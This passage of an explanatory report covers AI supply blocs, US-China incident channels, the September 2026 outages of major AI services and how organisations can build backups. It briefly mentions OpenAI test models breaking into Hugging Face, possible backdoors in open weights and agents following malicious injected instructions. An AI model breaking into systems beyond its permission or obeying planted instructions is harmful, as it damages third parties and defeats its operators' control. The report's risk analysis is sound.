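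Splitting into blocs has a similarly mixed effect on political leverage. China is less vulnerable to American export controls if it makes its own chips, and other countries are less vulnerable to Chinese pressure if they can get minerals elsewhere. But the leading state in each bloc gains power over the other members, because they have no alternative supplier. Germany would be safer from Chinese pressure in a closed American bloc, but it would have less bargaining power the next time Washington withdrew a model.

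Most of these benefits are available without a split. A second foundry outside Taiwan, or a second maker of lithography machines that sold to everyone, would reduce shared failures, competition problems and leverage. The strongest argument for separation is that it doesn't require trust. A government that expects war, or expects its rival to cut it off anyway, can't count on the market staying open.

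### Would rival blocs still warn each other?

Cyberattacks cross between trading blocs, so both sides would benefit from sharing warnings. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

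In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

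The break-in at Hugging Face shows why such a channel could matter. If OpenAI's test models had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government. A quick message could have prevented a dangerous response if Beijing had believed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. This seems right, since a warning from strangers is easy to dismiss as a trick.

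Rivals also have reasons not to warn each other about security holes. A warning reveals that the sender knows about the hole, and an intelligence agency may want to use it first. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security holes in their products to the government within two days. That December, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, to the American foundation behind it without promptly telling the regulators. The early warning helped protect users everywhere, including in China. Engineers could keep sharing such warnings across a divided market only if their governments let them.

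Wider agreements have made less progress. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. American companies can still send alerts without their government's signature, which makes the agreement more useful than the list of countries suggests, but it has no obvious way to reach Chinese developers.

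On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026)). Four days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump had opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi had urged the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Guterres is therefore unlikely to get binding rules that cover American developers by his deadline. An alert system requires much less of governments, because each can join without accepting limits on its own models or inspections of its data centres.

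## How can users keep working when an AI provider fails or is cut off?

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok began to fail within about 80 minutes of one another. Many people who switched from one to another would have found that the second wasn't working either.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Provider reported a fix | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
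| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | About 14:43 | 15:17, followed by more errors | A routing error |

These times come from CircleID, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. ITPro reports that OpenAI closed its incident at 16:15, while Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 16:55.

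Google's Gemini probably kept working for most people. Users reported problems (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*), but Google announced no outage. The tracking site Downdetector collected about 500 complaints about Gemini, compared with more than 35,000 at the peak for ChatGPT.

No provider mentioned an attack, and their explanations describe ordinary faults. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its network was working normally.

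Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "compute partners" for the outage (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of those partners and rents the company's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). A week later, 杨 reported in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* that construction work had hit a power line serving the Memphis site, and that SpaceX said the failure had affected Anthropic and Google. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this. No published source links OpenAI's routing error to the Memphis power failure.

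There is little evidence that people locked out of Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT, as some users suggested. ChatGPT has so many more users than Claude and Grok that it could probably have absorbed theirs.

### What a second provider is worth

OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over 90 days (about 8 hours of downtime), and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its Claude website (about 13 hours), according to Notebookcheck. These averages can obscure outages. OpenAI listed Codex at 100% the day after it had failed.

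Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours,

or about 13 minutes a year. Now suppose they also share a data centre or a network, and a fault there stops both of them 0.1% of the time. That alone adds

0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 hours,

so a customer with both subscriptions has no service for about 9 hours a year, 40 times as long. A third provider that relies on the same shared part would cut the 13 minutes to about four seconds but leave the 8.8 hours untouched.

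A backup with different dependencies is therefore more useful than just another subscription, but customers can rarely see what their providers depend on. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI, the coding-tool company Cursor and the model developer Reflection as users of one data centre. A programmer who pays for Cursor and keeps Anthropic's Claude in reserve may not know that both companies use the same data centre. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge such risks when providers don't explain their outages.

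### Which backup helps with which threat

| Backup | Helps with | Doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| A second region | A power cut, fire or military strike at one site | Software errors that spread to every region, or a government order |
| A second American provider | An outage or deliberate overload at one company | A shared data centre, or an American order that covers both |
| An open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Provider outages, withdrawn models and lost internet connections | A local power cut, or a hidden flaw in the model |
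| A manual procedure | The loss of every AI system at once | Large volumes of work, or staff who are out of practice |

Customers of a closed model usually can't choose which region serves their requests, so they rely on the provider to plan for outages. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers cut off traffic to a region, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers began moving traffic elsewhere after about an hour. But once the network had recovered, the supplier's automatic DDoS protection started dropping legitimate traffic in other regions. The incident lasted almost seven hours, and having a second region helped only with the first part.

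Other faults have nothing to do with location. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference software and operations. A second region helps most against infrastructure failures, because a provider often installs the same configuration and software everywhere. OpenAI reports that in another incident, one faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the programming interface together. Customers could not have avoided the disruption by switching between these products.

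A second American provider would have helped a foreign customer in June 2026, because the order to Anthropic covered only two models. But the US government could send the same order to several developers, so a customer in Berlin that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI could lose access to both. Adding a European provider, or an open-weight model on a European server, would reduce that risk.

Switching providers automatically takes some care, because the second model may not know what the user said earlier. Many companies use a gateway, a program that sends each request to another provider if the first one fails. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells such software, tested this problem. The second model recalled earlier facts in 99.2% of 750 switches when their gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but the figure was close to zero when it forwarded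 only the latest message. The comparison overstates the benefit of their product, because many applications already send the whole conversation with every request. Losing the earlier conversation is a bigger problem when the provider stores it, because the customer then can't access it during an outage.

Pandey and Singh also found that a gateway can overwhelm the backup provider. With 100 conversations running at once, retries at fixed intervals kept exceeding the backup provider's limits until it blocked them all. They solved this by waiting longer after each failure and randomly varying the delay, so that the requests didn't all arrive together.

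The gateway is also a new shared dependency. In March, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. A company that installs a gateway to survive an outage should at least keep a way to reach its backup without going through the gateway.

A gateway that switches providers only when it receives error messages doesn't help if the service stays up but gets worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. Such a gateway would have kept sending requests to Claude. Customers can catch some of these problems by regularly running a fixed set of test questions.

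A manual procedure is the only backup in the table that needs no AI. It works best if managers decide in advance which tasks can wait. If AI normally answers 1,600 of a help desk's 2,000 daily questions and staff answer 400, the staff can't suddenly answer all 2,000, but they can answer those already classed as urgent. Staff also need occasional practice and access to the records the AI was using. An organisation that runs AI agents has to know which tasks the agents left half finished, or staff may pay the same invoice twice.

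### What switching costs

Open-weight models can now do much of this work, though they still make more mistakes. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

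Whether the cheaper model saves money depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task costs $1 with Opus and $0.10 with Ergo, and a person needs $10 worth of time to do any task that the model fails. The average cost per task is then

$1 + 0.15 × $10 = $2.50 with Opus, and $0.10 + 0.35 × $10 = $3.60 with Ergo.

Ergo is the more expensive choice on a normal day, but it is a very good backup during an outage, when the alternative is to pay a person $10 for each task.

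Running a large model locally requires expensive hardware. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, which has a trillion parameters according to The Next Web. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so they would fit on eight chips, which would cost $240,000 at $30,000 each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 20 chips, or $600,000. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter roughly halves the number of chips and the cost, but can make the answers slightly worse.

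Renting chips is cheaper for a backup that a company rarely uses, but none may be available when everyone else's provider has failed too. Notebookcheck points to small models as another option, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such a model can't match the large ones, but it could summarise documents or sort emails during an outage of a few hours.

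Companies can easily underestimate how much retesting a backup model needs. Instructions written for one model may produce a different format or decision with another, and an agent may call the wrong tool. A company has to test its backup before an outage to avoid discovering these problems while customers are waiting, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. A cheaper alternative is to buy the same model from another seller, which requires much less retesting. Amazon and Google both offer Claude through their own clouds, which can help when Anthropic's website or login system fails, but wouldn't help if the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model.

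### Should a backup depend on Chinese weights?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an organisation that avoids them has to accept a weaker backup. Running a Chinese model locally addresses the privacy objection to Chinese apps, but not the fear that the model contains a backdoor.

Nobody appears to have shown that a leading Chinese developer has planted a backdoor in its weights. American and European weights could contain backdoors too, but a user may reasonably think a rival government is more likely to demand one. Wherever the weights come from, a backup model that drafts text for a person to check is much safer than an agent that can change a company's software.

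A model with weak defences can be dangerous even if its developer intends no harm. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. The centre may not be impartial, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls. Newer Chinese models may also do better. Still, a company should repeat such tests on its own backup model before giving it access to email or files.

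Whether there are legal objections to using a Chinese model depends on the user. An American agency or contractor may have to follow a ban on certain Chinese models, and a private company may have promised its customers not to use them. American accusations of illicit distillation add some uncertainty, because Washington could later penalise the developers. A trade blacklist mainly restricts what Americans may sell to a listed company, so it wouldn't automatically outlaw copies that users have already downloaded.

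As backups, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 avoid most of these objections. A user outside the United States may prefer Mistral because it is French, though the US government would find it very hard to withdraw even Ergo once the weights are on the user's own server. A Chinese model is easier to justify when the user would otherwise have no backup, and when the model has no access to secrets or important systems.

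### Do continuity rules cover AI providers?

Banks already have to plan for the loss of a supplier, and the rules are generally broad enough to include AI. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to test their continuity plans at least once a year. If a digital service supports a critical or important function, they also need a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting their business. A hosted AI model can count as such a service, but a bank that uses one only to draft advertisements would probably not need an exit plan for it.

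These duties fall on the bank. DORA lets European supervisors oversee a supplier directly only if they have designated it as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Under that list, if a bank buys Claude through Amazon, supervisors can directly oversee Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic, which develops Claude.

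Since March 2025, British rules have required banks to be able to keep disruption to their important services within set limits. American regulators jointly advised banks in 2023 to plan for a supplier's failure, but their guidance isn't legally binding.

US law requires federal agencies to have continuity plans for their information systems, including those that contractors run. The EU's NIS2 directive requires central governments to manage backups and prepare for crises. It also covers cloud companies but doesn't list AI developers as a separate category, so whether it covers a particular developer may depend on whether its service counts as cloud computing. Neither law specifically requires a second AI model, and a manual procedure could satisfy them if it kept the service running.

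The exit plans also depend on having more time than customers had in June 2026. Under DORA, a contract for a critical or important function must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. But Anthropic switched off Fable within hours, and a contract with a European bank would not have allowed Anthropic to ignore the order.
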